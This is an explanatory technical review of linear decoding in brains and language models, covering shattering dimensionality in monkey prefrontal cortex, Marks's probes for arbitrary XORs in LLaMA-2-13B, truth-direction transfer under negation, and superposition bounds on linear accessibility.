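Posani and colleagues regard high SD as easy to achieve. Nonlinear networks with random connections spread conditions out well, so a network may have nearly maximal SD before it learns anything. High SD is therefore poor evidence that a brain area or a network has learned anything about the variables in a task. Learning can still improve generalization and resistance to noise.

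### Learning can lower SD

Most such experiments record from animals that have already learned the task. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) instead recorded from two macaques starting in their first session, in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. The animals saw a colour and then a shape. They received a reward after a blue square or a green diamond but not after the other two combinations, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. Each shape was also either narrow or broad, but its width did not affect the reward.

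Colour, shape and width again give eight conditions and 35 dichotomies. Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons over 25 sessions, which they divided into four stages. Mean decoding accuracy over the 35 dichotomies fell significantly between the first stage and the last (P = 0.01). Accuracy fell for colour, shape and width, but not for XOR.

XOR was therefore about as decodable in the first stage, when the animals were only beginning to learn the rule, as in the last. But it generalized much better with learning, in that a decoder trained to read XOR from trials with some conditions became much better at reading it from trials with others. Researchers who measured only ordinary accuracy for XOR would have missed the effect of learning.

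Because XOR predicted reward, better generalization might only reflect the animals' expectation of it. Wójcik and colleagues controlled for this by adding two new colours that followed the same rules as the old ones. They tested whether a decoder could tell which of the two rules a colour signalled before the shape appeared, when the animal could not yet predict the reward. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly with learning, but decoders trained on the old colours became better at classifying the new ones, and vice versa. SD, now averaged over the three balanced dichotomies of the four colours, fell again.

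These results seem to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found lower dimensionality on error trials. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. Their animals were trained on the whole task from the start, and some information in it was never useful. Other experiments teach a task in parts or alternate between rules, so information that is irrelevant now may matter later. Wójcik's animals also only had to keep their eyes fixed on the screen, whereas Rigotti's monkeys had to use the remembered objects to choose a response. High dimensionality may therefore help with some tasks and be unnecessary for others.

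### SD as average control accuracy

SD and control accuracy both measure how well a decoder can learn arbitrary labels for recurring inputs. The relationship below is derived from the two definitions, and neither Hewitt and Liang nor Bernardi and colleagues tested it.

Suppose a language dataset contains equally many tokens of each word type, and a yes/no property V that depends only on the word type and is true of half the types. Each control task also labels half the types "yes" at random. If all the types occur in both the training and the test data, the average control accuracy over all such labellings is the SD of the activations, with word types as conditions. The average selectivity for V is then

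selectivity(V) = A(V) − SD ≤ 1 − SD

where A(V) is the accuracy for V. A high SD therefore leaves little room for selectivity, whichever variable we choose. We can apply the formula to the experiments by Bernardi and colleagues:

| Variable | Accuracy | SD | Implied selectivity | CCGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, anterior cingulate cortex before responses to the image | about 0.9 | 0.74 | about 0.16 | about 0.8 |
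| Context, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image | about 0.9 | 0.89 | about 0.01 | chance |
| Odd or even, digit network | close to 1 | 0.96 | at most 0.04 | significantly above random placement |

In the two brain areas, higher selectivity goes with higher CCGP, but the digit network doesn't fit this pattern. It was trained to distinguish odd from even digits, and this distinction generalizes to digits left out of the decoder's training. Yet its selectivity can't exceed 0.04, because the decoder can also read every arbitrary grouping. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a network failed to learn a variable.

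The formula also subtracts the same SD from the accuracy of every variable in the same activations, so selectivity ranks those variables exactly as accuracy does and cannot distinguish the two trained dichotomies of the digits from the other 33. The subtraction can change a ranking only when we compare different activations, such as two layers, or different probes.

The correspondence is much looser in practice, mainly because neuroscience experiments have so few conditions. With eight conditions and hundreds of neurons, SD depends mostly on noise. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, however, had far too few dimensions to fit arbitrary labels for the whole vocabulary. ELMo's activations could have an SD near 1 for eight common words but a much lower one for the whole vocabulary.

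With few conditions, random groupings are also more likely to resemble the real variable, which is why an area that encodes only context can have an SD of 0.63. With 1,000 word types, a random balanced labelling usually overlaps very little with any particular property, and the corresponding SD is about 0.51.

SD weights every condition equally and uses groups of equal size, whereas accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks depends heavily on common words, and some control tags are more frequent than others. Test words that don't appear in the training data also lower control accuracy, and SD has no equivalent to them.

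Neuroscientists usually treat differences between trials of the same condition as noise, but differences between tokens of the same word come partly from context, which may determine the word's part of speech. Part of speech is therefore not a dichotomy of word types. It becomes one if we treat each combination of word and part of speech as a condition, rather than each word, but then the random labels no longer match Hewitt and Liang's control task.

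CCGP has a closer counterpart in language research, which is to keep some word types out of the probe's training. But a decoder trained on only three conditions per group, as in the monkey experiment, may fail because it has seen too few examples to find the right direction. This is less likely to explain a failure with a language dataset, which can supply thousands of word types per group.

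## Linear probes for arbitrary XORs in a language model

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Marks (2024) tested whether a linear probe could read the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains the word "not". His design was similar to one common in neuroscience, which combines three yes/no variables into eight conditions. The probes read the XOR almost perfectly, even though a language model has no obvious use for it.

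### A dispute about probes trained without labels

The experiment grew out of an argument about Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues for training a probe without labels. CCS uses pairs of inputs with opposite truth values, such as a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". It trains the probe so that its probabilities for the two inputs add up to one, in the hope that the probe will track truth.

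*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves that a probe can achieve the best possible CCS score by using any yes/no feature of the questions instead of truth. For example, suppose each question contains one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed". A probe can achieve the best score by answering "true" for "banana" questions and "false" for "shed" questions when the input ends in "Yes", and the reverse when it ends in "No". This probe computes an XOR of the irrelevant word and the answer.

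The theorem allows any form of probe, but a linear probe can find this solution only if the activations make the XOR linearly readable, which Marks doubted. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that a model with linear directions for two features may well have one for their XOR too. He claimed this only for the paper's setting and called anything broader speculation. He gave two reasons why a model might benefit from an XOR direction. First, with one direction each for a, b and their XOR, later layers can compute any yes/no function of a and b with a single weighted sum. Second, when a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", whether the answer is correct is an XOR of the answer and the statement's truth value.

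Marks ran the experiment to refute the general version of this claim, but concluded that "Rohin was right and I was wrong". In the post, he uses "linearly represents" to mean only that an accurate linear probe exists, though he would normally also require the model to use the probe's direction.

### Eight kinds of statement about cities

Marks started with about 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country and the negations of the same statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Invented statements about Lima show the eight resulting conditions:

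| Statement | Alice | "not" | True | Alice XOR "not" | "not" XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Lima is in Norway. | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Lima is in Peru. | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Lima is not in Peru. | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bob: The city of Lima is not in Norway. | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alice: The city of Lima is in Norway. | yes | no | no | yes | no |
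| Alice: The city of Lima is in Peru. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Lima is not in Peru. | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Alice: The city of Lima is not in Norway. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Unlike the column before it, the last column has a natural meaning, since it is "yes" whenever the statement without "not" would be true.

The model was LLaMA-2-13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Marks recorded the stream at layer 14 on the final token, which is a full stop in every statement, so all the information about the statement had to come from earlier tokens. He trained the probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

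Linear probes recovered the three basic features. They also recovered the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried. This held when the name came at the end of the statement instead of the beginning. It also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", even though it is hard to imagine a use for the XOR of those two words.

If the eight conditions formed the corners of a box, a linear probe could get at most 75% accuracy on the XOR of any two features. An OR rule, for example, would answer "yes" if the statement has "Alice", "not" or both, and would be wrong only when it has both. The conditions in LLaMA-2-13B must therefore differ from a box enough for a probe to detect the difference in new statements.

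Marks also centred the negated and unnegated statements separately by subtracting each group's mean activation, after which a linear probe can no longer distinguish the two groups. Probes could still classify statements by the XOR of "Alice" and "not" and by the XOR of "not" and truth. For a perfect box, centring would have lowered the best possible accuracy on these XORs from 75% to 50%, because it moves the corners that differ only in "not" to the same place.

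The last test measured how well truth probes transfer to kinds of statements missing from their training data. Probes trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but probes trained on statements without "not" worked much less well on statements with it.

### Why a readable XOR should spoil transfer

The successful transfer from Alice to Bob is puzzling, because a readable XOR should make it fail. Let a be the feature the probe is meant to learn and b an unrelated feature, each with the value +1 for yes and −1 for no. Their XOR is then x = −ab. Suppose the activation is

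h = αa·u_a + βb·u_b + γx·u_x + noise

where u_a, u_b and u_x are perpendicular directions of length one, and α, β and γ are the strengths of the three features.

If b is "no" in every training example, x always equals a, so the training data cannot distinguish the two. It might seem that the probe has to pick one of them. In fact logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, combines both directions. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best weights are proportional to the strengths, αu_a + γu_x, and without the noise the score is

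- (α² + γ²)a when b is "no", as in training
- (α² − γ²)a when b is "yes", because x then equals −a

With equal strengths, the second score is zero for every input. Only the noise decides the answer, and accuracy falls to 50%.

This would be a serious problem for probing. For example, a probe trained only on statements about geography could, by the argument above, fail completely on another topic. Marks would previously have expected the single topic to do no harm, because a topic that never varies cannot be correlated with truth. Shah considers this an ordinary case of misleading correlation, since a and the XOR coincide in the training data. Marks accepts that description but sees no practical way to balance a dataset against every possible combination of features.

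In practice, probes often transfer at least partly to new kinds of data, so the strengths can't usually be equal. Shah pointed out that if a is twice as strong as the XOR, the probe should still classify every input correctly when b changes, only with less confidence. The table applies the formula to a noisy case in which α is three times the standard deviation of the noise:

| Strength of the XOR relative to a | Accuracy of an XOR probe trained on balanced data | Accuracy on a when b is the same as in training | Accuracy on a when b changes |
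|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | over 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14.6% |

In the last three rows the XOR probe is almost perfect, while transfer ranges from 80% to well below chance. The near-perfect accuracies that Marks found for XORs therefore don't predict whether a probe for a basic feature will transfer, because that depends on relative strength.

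Marks examined strength using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The word "not" was visible along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards. This fits the successful transfer from Alice to Bob, although one commenter doubted that the difference in strength was large enough to explain it. Newgas (2025) found in *Compressed Computation* that reading an XOR in a small artificial network takes larger weights than reading a basic feature, so the usual penalty on large weights steers probes towards the basic feature.

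### Negation as a case where transfer reverses

When b is the word "not", the XOR can be stronger than truth. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction to statements without "not" in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The AUC was 0.981 on new statements without "not" but 0.079 on negated statements, so among negated statements the direction usually scored false ones above true ones.

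Vicidomini also fitted a truth direction to the negated statements. The cosine between the two directions was −0.415, which means that they point partly in opposite directions. In the model above, the first direction is αu_a + γu_x and the second is αu_a − γu_x, so their cosine is

(α² − γ²) / (α² + γ²)

Setting this equal to −0.415 implies that the XOR is about 1.6 times as strong as truth, which is enough to reverse the probe's answers. Averaging the two truth directions cancels the XOR component, and the resulting direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. This supports the argument about transfer and suggests varying b in the training data as a remedy, though that requires knowing which b to vary.

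The relative strength of the truth and XOR directions changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a general truth direction with the XOR direction, which classifies negated statements the wrong way round. At layer 7, the XOR direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the XOR direction. A probe trained only on statements without "not" should therefore reverse its answers on negated statements in early layers and transfer better to them in later layers.

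Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used the same city statements with Llama-2-7b, a smaller relative of Marks's model. They found three perpendicular directions, one each for truth, the presence of "not", and the truth of the statement without "not". The argument about transfer assumes this arrangement.

None of these three studies provides evidence about arbitrary XORs, because it is useful for a model to represent whether Lima is in Peru before it takes "not" into account. On this view, the fact about Lima is the basic feature, and the truth of the full statement is the XOR of that fact and the presence of "not".

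### A network with shuffled weights

Probes might succeed on arbitrary XORs by chance. A transformer repeatedly applies nonlinear functions to thousands of numbers, so some direction might happen to separate the XOR groups. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's parameter arrays, which destroys what the model learned but keeps many statistical properties of the weights.

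Probes on the shuffled network could still detect the "Alice" and "not" features, because each word always enters the network as the same vector. They could not detect whether a statement was true, and their accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was no higher than the 75% that an OR rule achieves.

Nonlinearity and width alone are therefore not enough to make this XOR readable, at least with this amount of data. The result seems to conflict with Posani and colleagues' view that random nonlinear networks spread conditions out well. Noise may explain the difference. The activation at the full stop also varies with the city and the country, and a random network may combine "Alice" and "not" too weakly for the combination to stand out against that noise. A probe with many more training statements might still find the XOR.

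In a comment on the post, Fabien Roger described a simpler version in which he passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random layers and probed for the XOR of two coordinates. The probe could recover the XOR when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when each feature appeared only once. Roger noted that transformers often carry redundant copies of a feature, though perhaps not enough to produce this effect.

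### By-product, useful computation or interference

Even with the control, the XORs may be a by-product of something the model learned. Marks gives the example of the first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan". It is useful for a model to compute whether both are present, because together they identify a famous person. If the model stores the result along a separate direction, a probe can read the XOR of the two names, just as the neuron for blue triangles made the XOR of colour and shape readable.

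A category that combines "Alice" with "not" is unlikely to be useful, but the model may compute many other features that are slightly correlated with the combination, and a probe could add up their weak signals. Marks considered this the most likely explanation, but found it surprising that weak signals would add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

A commenter called Hoagy suggested interference instead. In this explanation, the model's representation of a changes slightly when b is present, even though the model never computes the XOR. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens, have a fixed amount of attention to distribute. If the same head helps copy information from both "Alice" and "not", it will contribute less of each when both are present. A consistent difference of this kind moves one of the four combinations of a and b out of the plane of the other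 three, and a probe can use it to read the XOR.

Interference would also explain why the XOR directions are weak. Suppose that b's presence changes the shift that a produces, and that this change is perpendicular to the shift and a fifth as large. The XOR is then about a tenth as strong as a. A probe for a would transfer almost perfectly, but the XOR would be readable only if there were very little noise in its direction.

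Third, the model may compute XORs because they are useful. Shah argued that combining features with "not" may be what a model needs to process negation. Marks replied that this can't explain the XOR of "true" and "banana", unless the model has learned to compute XORs in general, regardless of which ones will be useful. Gwern Branwen found that plausible. Early layers have little information about the task, so they might compute many combinations in advance, from which later layers select the useful ones. On this view, the XORs should disappear in models trained to be sparse, and removing them should make it harder for a model to learn from examples in its prompt.

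Shah expects that both by-products and useful computation play a part, and that XORs of many features are much rarer than XORs of two. The difference affects how much a model would have to represent. N features can be combined by XOR in 2^N − 1 ways, counting each feature on its own. With thirteen features there are 8,191 combinations, more than LLaMA-2-13B has dimensions, so the model could not give each one its own perpendicular direction. By comparison, a hundred features have only 4,950 XORs of two.

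### Small data and a failed replication

The probes were trained on about 2,400 statements, using activations with 5,120 dimensions. With fewer statements than dimensions, Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe can ordinarily fit any labels, so the evidence comes from the probes' accuracy on the roughly 600 held-out statements.

Commenters including Roger and Ryan Greenblatt were more concerned that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below the roughly 50% expected of a probe that has learned nothing. Marks traced the problem to how he had split the data. Suppose ten statements mention India and exactly five are true. If a random split puts five true and three false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will get both wrong.

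This effect lowers accuracy, so it cannot account for the successful XOR probes. A different overlap between the training and test sets could have raised accuracy for the XOR of "not" and truth. This XOR is the same for a statement and its negation, so if the statement is in the training set and its negation is in the test set, a probe that has memorized the city and country can guess the answer. The same guess would be wrong for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because a statement and its negation have the same name but differ in "not". Neither effect can therefore explain the result for this arbitrary XOR. Marks later repeated the experiment with 10,000 pieces of random text, mainly to check that the very low accuracies do not occur with more data.

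One commenter had trouble reproducing the result. They put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed an unnamed internal model for the XOR of the name and whether the review was positive. Probes for the two basic features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. If a probe reads the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, predicting the OR of the two features scores 70% on the XOR task, so these results show little sign of a separate XOR direction. The commenter had low confidence in their result. Another comment reported that in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

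The evidence for arbitrary XORs comes mainly from one informal experiment on one model, and results elsewhere are mixed. There appears to be no published replication from 2025 or 2026 that uses features as unrelated as "Alice" and "not".

### Measuring all 35 dichotomies in language models

Marks tested only a few of the 35 balanced dichotomies of his eight conditions, but his results suggest a high shattering dimensionality (SD). If the three basic features and their three pairwise XORs each have their own direction, the average activations for the eight conditions span six dimensions. Without noise, a hyperplane could then separate every balanced dichotomy except three-way parity, and SD would be close to 1.

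Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, come closest to measuring shattering dimensionality directly. They tested eleven Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on a text version of a task like the one Bernardi and colleagues gave monkeys. Each trial shows one of four invented words, such as "baf", and the model must answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5. The task has two contexts, and switching between them reverses the correct answer for every word.

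Zeng and Wang defined eight conditions by combining context, response and reward. They recorded activations just before the response, combined those from the middle layers into one vector, and sampled 15 correct trials per condition. For all 35 balanced dichotomies, they measured a linear decoder's held-out accuracy and its accuracy on conditions left out of training (CCGP). They plot the 35 accuracies but don't report their mean, so there is no single shattering dimensionality to compare with the values from monkeys.

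In some sessions, after seeing one answer reversed, a model gave the new correct answer for words it had not yet seen since the switch. Decoding accuracy for context was 0.86 in these sessions and 0.73 in the others, while CCGP was 0.67 and 0.58. A probe could therefore often decode the context, but it generalized only weakly to new combinations of response and reward.

One of the 35 dichotomies is an XOR that is easy for the models. In each context, two words share the answer "left" and the other two share "right", and switching context reverses all four answers. The XOR of context and response therefore identifies which pair a word belongs to. The pair should be easy to decode, because the word has just appeared in the input and decoders could distinguish any two of the words with about 99% accuracy.

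In the lower layers, decoders for context also scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, averaging 0.45 and 0.35 in the two groups of sessions. The cause may be one that Marks found in his own data. Suppose the activations depend almost entirely on the word, and each word is equally common in both contexts. If more of a word's trials are held out from one context, the other context is more common in that word's training trials. The decoder then learns to predict that context, which is wrong for most of the word's held-out trials. Any such errors would lower the mean accuracy over all 35 dichotomies, so an SD calculated from these data could be too low.

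## What superposition predicts about linear decoding

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably has to represent far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once. Because of the overlap, a readout for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference.

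### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores five yes/no features in two dimensions, as unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation and the feature's vector. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81.

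| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in the first two rows. In the third row, the only readout above the threshold is for feature 2, which is inactive. The activation is identical to that of feature 2 alone at 62% strength.

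Directions in a wide network can be much closer to perpendicular. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. If 16 features are active, the interference in another feature's readout is typically about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.5. With 100 active features, the interference is typically about 0.16, and an inactive feature passes the threshold about once in 1,500 inputs. If the network stores a million features, about 700 inactive ones would therefore pass on every input, along with the 100 active ones.

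Researchers had speculated about superposition for some time before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small trained networks. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network used perpendicular directions for the two features whose errors counted most and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions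 that form a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because interference outweighed the benefit of the extra features. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

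### Readable features and readable groupings

Superposition and high shattering dimensionality (SD) can each occur without the other. Superposition means that many features each have a readable direction, whereas high SD means that a linear decoder can read arbitrary groupings of a few conditions.

A network can have a shattering dimensionality (SD) of 1 without superposition. For example, if each of eight neurons responds to a different one of eight conditions, a linear probe can separate any group of conditions from the rest by giving positive weights to that group's neurons and negative weights to the others. There is no superposition because the network has only eight features, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others.

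Suppose a network stores 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, and each activation is the sum of the active features' directions. If a researcher varies three of the features independently of all the others, the average activations for the eight combinations form the corners of a slanted cube, so a linear decoder can't separate them by the XOR of any two of the three features. The other 99,997 features don't help, because none of them depends on the combination. Overlapping directions alone therefore don't make XORs linearly decodable.

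Shattering dimensionality (SD) also depends on the choice of conditions. If the researcher instead picks eight inputs that each activate a different feature, the eight directions are nearly perpendicular and a linear probe can decode every grouping. Without noise, the same network would have an SD of about 0.77 in the first experiment and 1 in the second.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

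Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is linear representation, which means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + … + z_ma_m

Here z_i is the value of feature i, a_i is its representation vector, and m is the number of features. The second claim is linear accessibility, which means that every feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with h is always within a small error ε of z_i. Substituting the sum for h shows where the errors come from:

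b_i · h = z_i(b_i · a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j(b_i · a_j)

The second term is the interference from the other active features. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to keep every readout accurate whenever at most k features are active.

| Method of reading the features | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

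The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals with few nonzero values from a small number of measurements. In both rows, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays fixed. Doubling k, the number of active features, roughly doubles the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the number linear probes need.

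The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If the dot product of any two directions is smaller than ε/k, k active features can add at most ε to any readout. Keeping all the dot products that small takes on the order of (k/ε)² log m dimensions.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues arrange the dot products b_i · a_j in an m × m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to respond to its own feature. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, some of the other entries must be large. At least one probe therefore receives interference of more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these shift the readout in the same direction, so an input that activates those k features makes the error larger than ε. They prove the same lower bound for yes/no features when each probe only has to put its readout on the correct side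 of a threshold, so adding a bias or a ReLU to the probe does not avoid it.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. They get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear probes, and note that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. But they set the unknown constant factors to 1, so these figures do not show where the limits lie for a real network. The constants can be large. With an allowed error of 0.5, the random directions in Garg and colleagues' proof would need about 2.2 million dimensions.

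### Worst cases and typical inputs

The factor of k² comes from requiring the probes to work on every possible combination of features, including the one that interferes most with a given probe. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead what happens for a fixed set of k active features when the directions are random. Without other noise, all the readouts are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

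d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions needed now grows in proportion to k. For a million features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. The worst-case construction guarantees accurate readouts for only four.

Vompa's result is probably closer to what a probing study measures, because a test set contains typical inputs rather than the worst possible ones. However, it assumes that feature directions are uniformly random, which may not be true in a trained network. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may point in similar directions. The interference then helps a probe on most inputs but could cause an error on a phrase like "Christmas in July". Vompa writes that how much language models rely on linear accessibility is still unknown.

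### Implications for a probe that finds a direction

These bounds concern all m features at once, so a successful probe for one feature does not test them. Even a network with very few dimensions could have one dedicated to an important feature. The theory also starts from a given list of features, so when a probe decodes a label chosen by a researcher, we cannot use the theory to determine whether that label is one of the network's features or a grouping that happens to be separable.

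The probe's direction may also differ from the direction that represents the feature. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the vector (1, 0) represents "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) represents "happy". The probe vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) read the two features perfectly, because each has a dot product of 1 with its own feature and 0 with the other. But the "cat" probe is 53° away from the vector that represents "cat", because it has to be perpendicular to the one that represents "happy".

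Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's probe vector and representation vector can be almost perpendicular. The two must point in nearly the same direction only if both have length close to 1 and the allowed error is small. A probe's weights therefore show how to read a feature while avoiding the other features in the training data, but not necessarily how the network writes it.

Features missing from the training data are also a problem, because training does not penalize the probe for responding to them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated this by storing features in superposition and leaving certain combinations out of the training set. They compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which searches separately for the few active features that best explain each activation. With up to 500 features, sparse coding had an accuracy of 0.92 on the new combinations, compared with 0.83 for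 the probe.

Sparse coding had to learn the feature directions from data, and with many more features it learned them poorly and scored below the probe. When the researchers supplied the true directions, it scored about 0.97 at every size up to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained the information that the linear probe missed. Some of the probe's errors may have come from misleading correlations in the training data. Leaving out combinations creates these correlations, and they can harm a probe even without superposition.

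The evidence from language models is weaker. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy and linear probes 95.6% on Gemma-2-2B activations from eight text-classification datasets. These datasets do not test new combinations of features, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) studies models' own errors and reports that interference between features predicts how well models handle new combinations.

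A network may contain and use information that a linear probe fails to decode. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. This output network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in the training runs where the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle. Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers have to store many features linearly because their output layers are linear. That argument applies only to features that a linear part of the network reads.

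### Computing combinations of features

Overlapping directions alone do not make XORs readable, so the explanation must involve nonlinear computation. The simplest case is AND, which is true when both features are true. A linear probe that can read two features and their AND accurately enough can also read their XOR, as with the neuron for blue triangles.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study networks that make the ANDs of all pairs of features readable. They require each readout to be within a small error of 0 or 1, which is stricter than requiring a hyperplane to separate the inputs where it should be 1 from those where it should be 0. If two features are merely separable, the margins can be so small that no further layer of neurons makes their AND separable.

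They prove that a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights is enough if the layer is wide and few features are active. To read the AND of two features, we add the activity of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtract the activity of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one of the features is active, both groups respond equally on average, so the difference is zero on average. If both are active, their effects reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference is positive. Other active features add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

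Newgas trained a toy network on the same task. It had 100 yes/no inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout had to produce the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of inputs. Every neuron contributed to every output, so no neurons were reserved for particular pairs. Nearly every input weight took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest.

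For any two inputs v_1 and v_2, this gives four classes of neurons. In class A both weights are 0.1, and in class C both are −0.25. In class B1 only v_1 has the positive weight, and in class B2 only v_2 does. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons respond as follows:

| v_1 | v_2 | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
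| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted sums of the four classes can produce any yes/no function of the two inputs:

v_1 AND v_2 = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C

v_1 XOR v_2 = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

v_1 = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

(Newgas's formula for v_1 swaps B1 and B2, which gives v_2.) The network's training did not involve XOR, but a linear readout can still produce it using larger weights. The absolute values of its weights add up to about 27, compared with 13 for v_1. The largest weight is on class C, which contains only about one neuron in sixteen. If each class's weight is spread evenly over its neurons, the XOR readout's weight vector is about 3.5 times as long as the one for v_1.

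Because these weights are larger, the usual penalty steers a probe towards v_1 when v_2 is always off in the training data. Newgas notes that a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights can sometimes have the opposite effect.

We can use the table to check how well such a probe would transfer. Suppose it weights each neuron by how much v_1 changes that neuron's activity when v_2 is off. Turning v_2 on shrinks the gap between the probe's scores for v_1 on and v_1 off by only about 13%, whereas a probe for the XOR would reverse its answers. But v_2 also raises both scores, leaving the score for v_1 off just below the old threshold. With any noise, the probe would make many mistakes unless the researcher adjusted the threshold.

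### Can interference explain the XORs in language models?

Together, these results suggest how a probe could read combinations of features that the network never uses. When feature directions overlap, or when weights are spread widely, two unrelated features send input to many of the same neurons. Because of the ReLU, a neuron's response to both features together usually differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. The difference may be tiny in a single neuron, but a probe can add up the differences across thousands of neurons. Newgas found similar readouts when the first layer kept its random initial weights, so the network does not have to learn the combinations.

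The effect depends on how many features are active. In Newgas's experiments, the solution began to break down at around 10 active inputs out of 100, particularly in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks produced about 0.4(v_1 + v_2) for each pair, and a linear readout cannot recover the XOR from that sum. Errors also grow quickly for combinations of more than two features.

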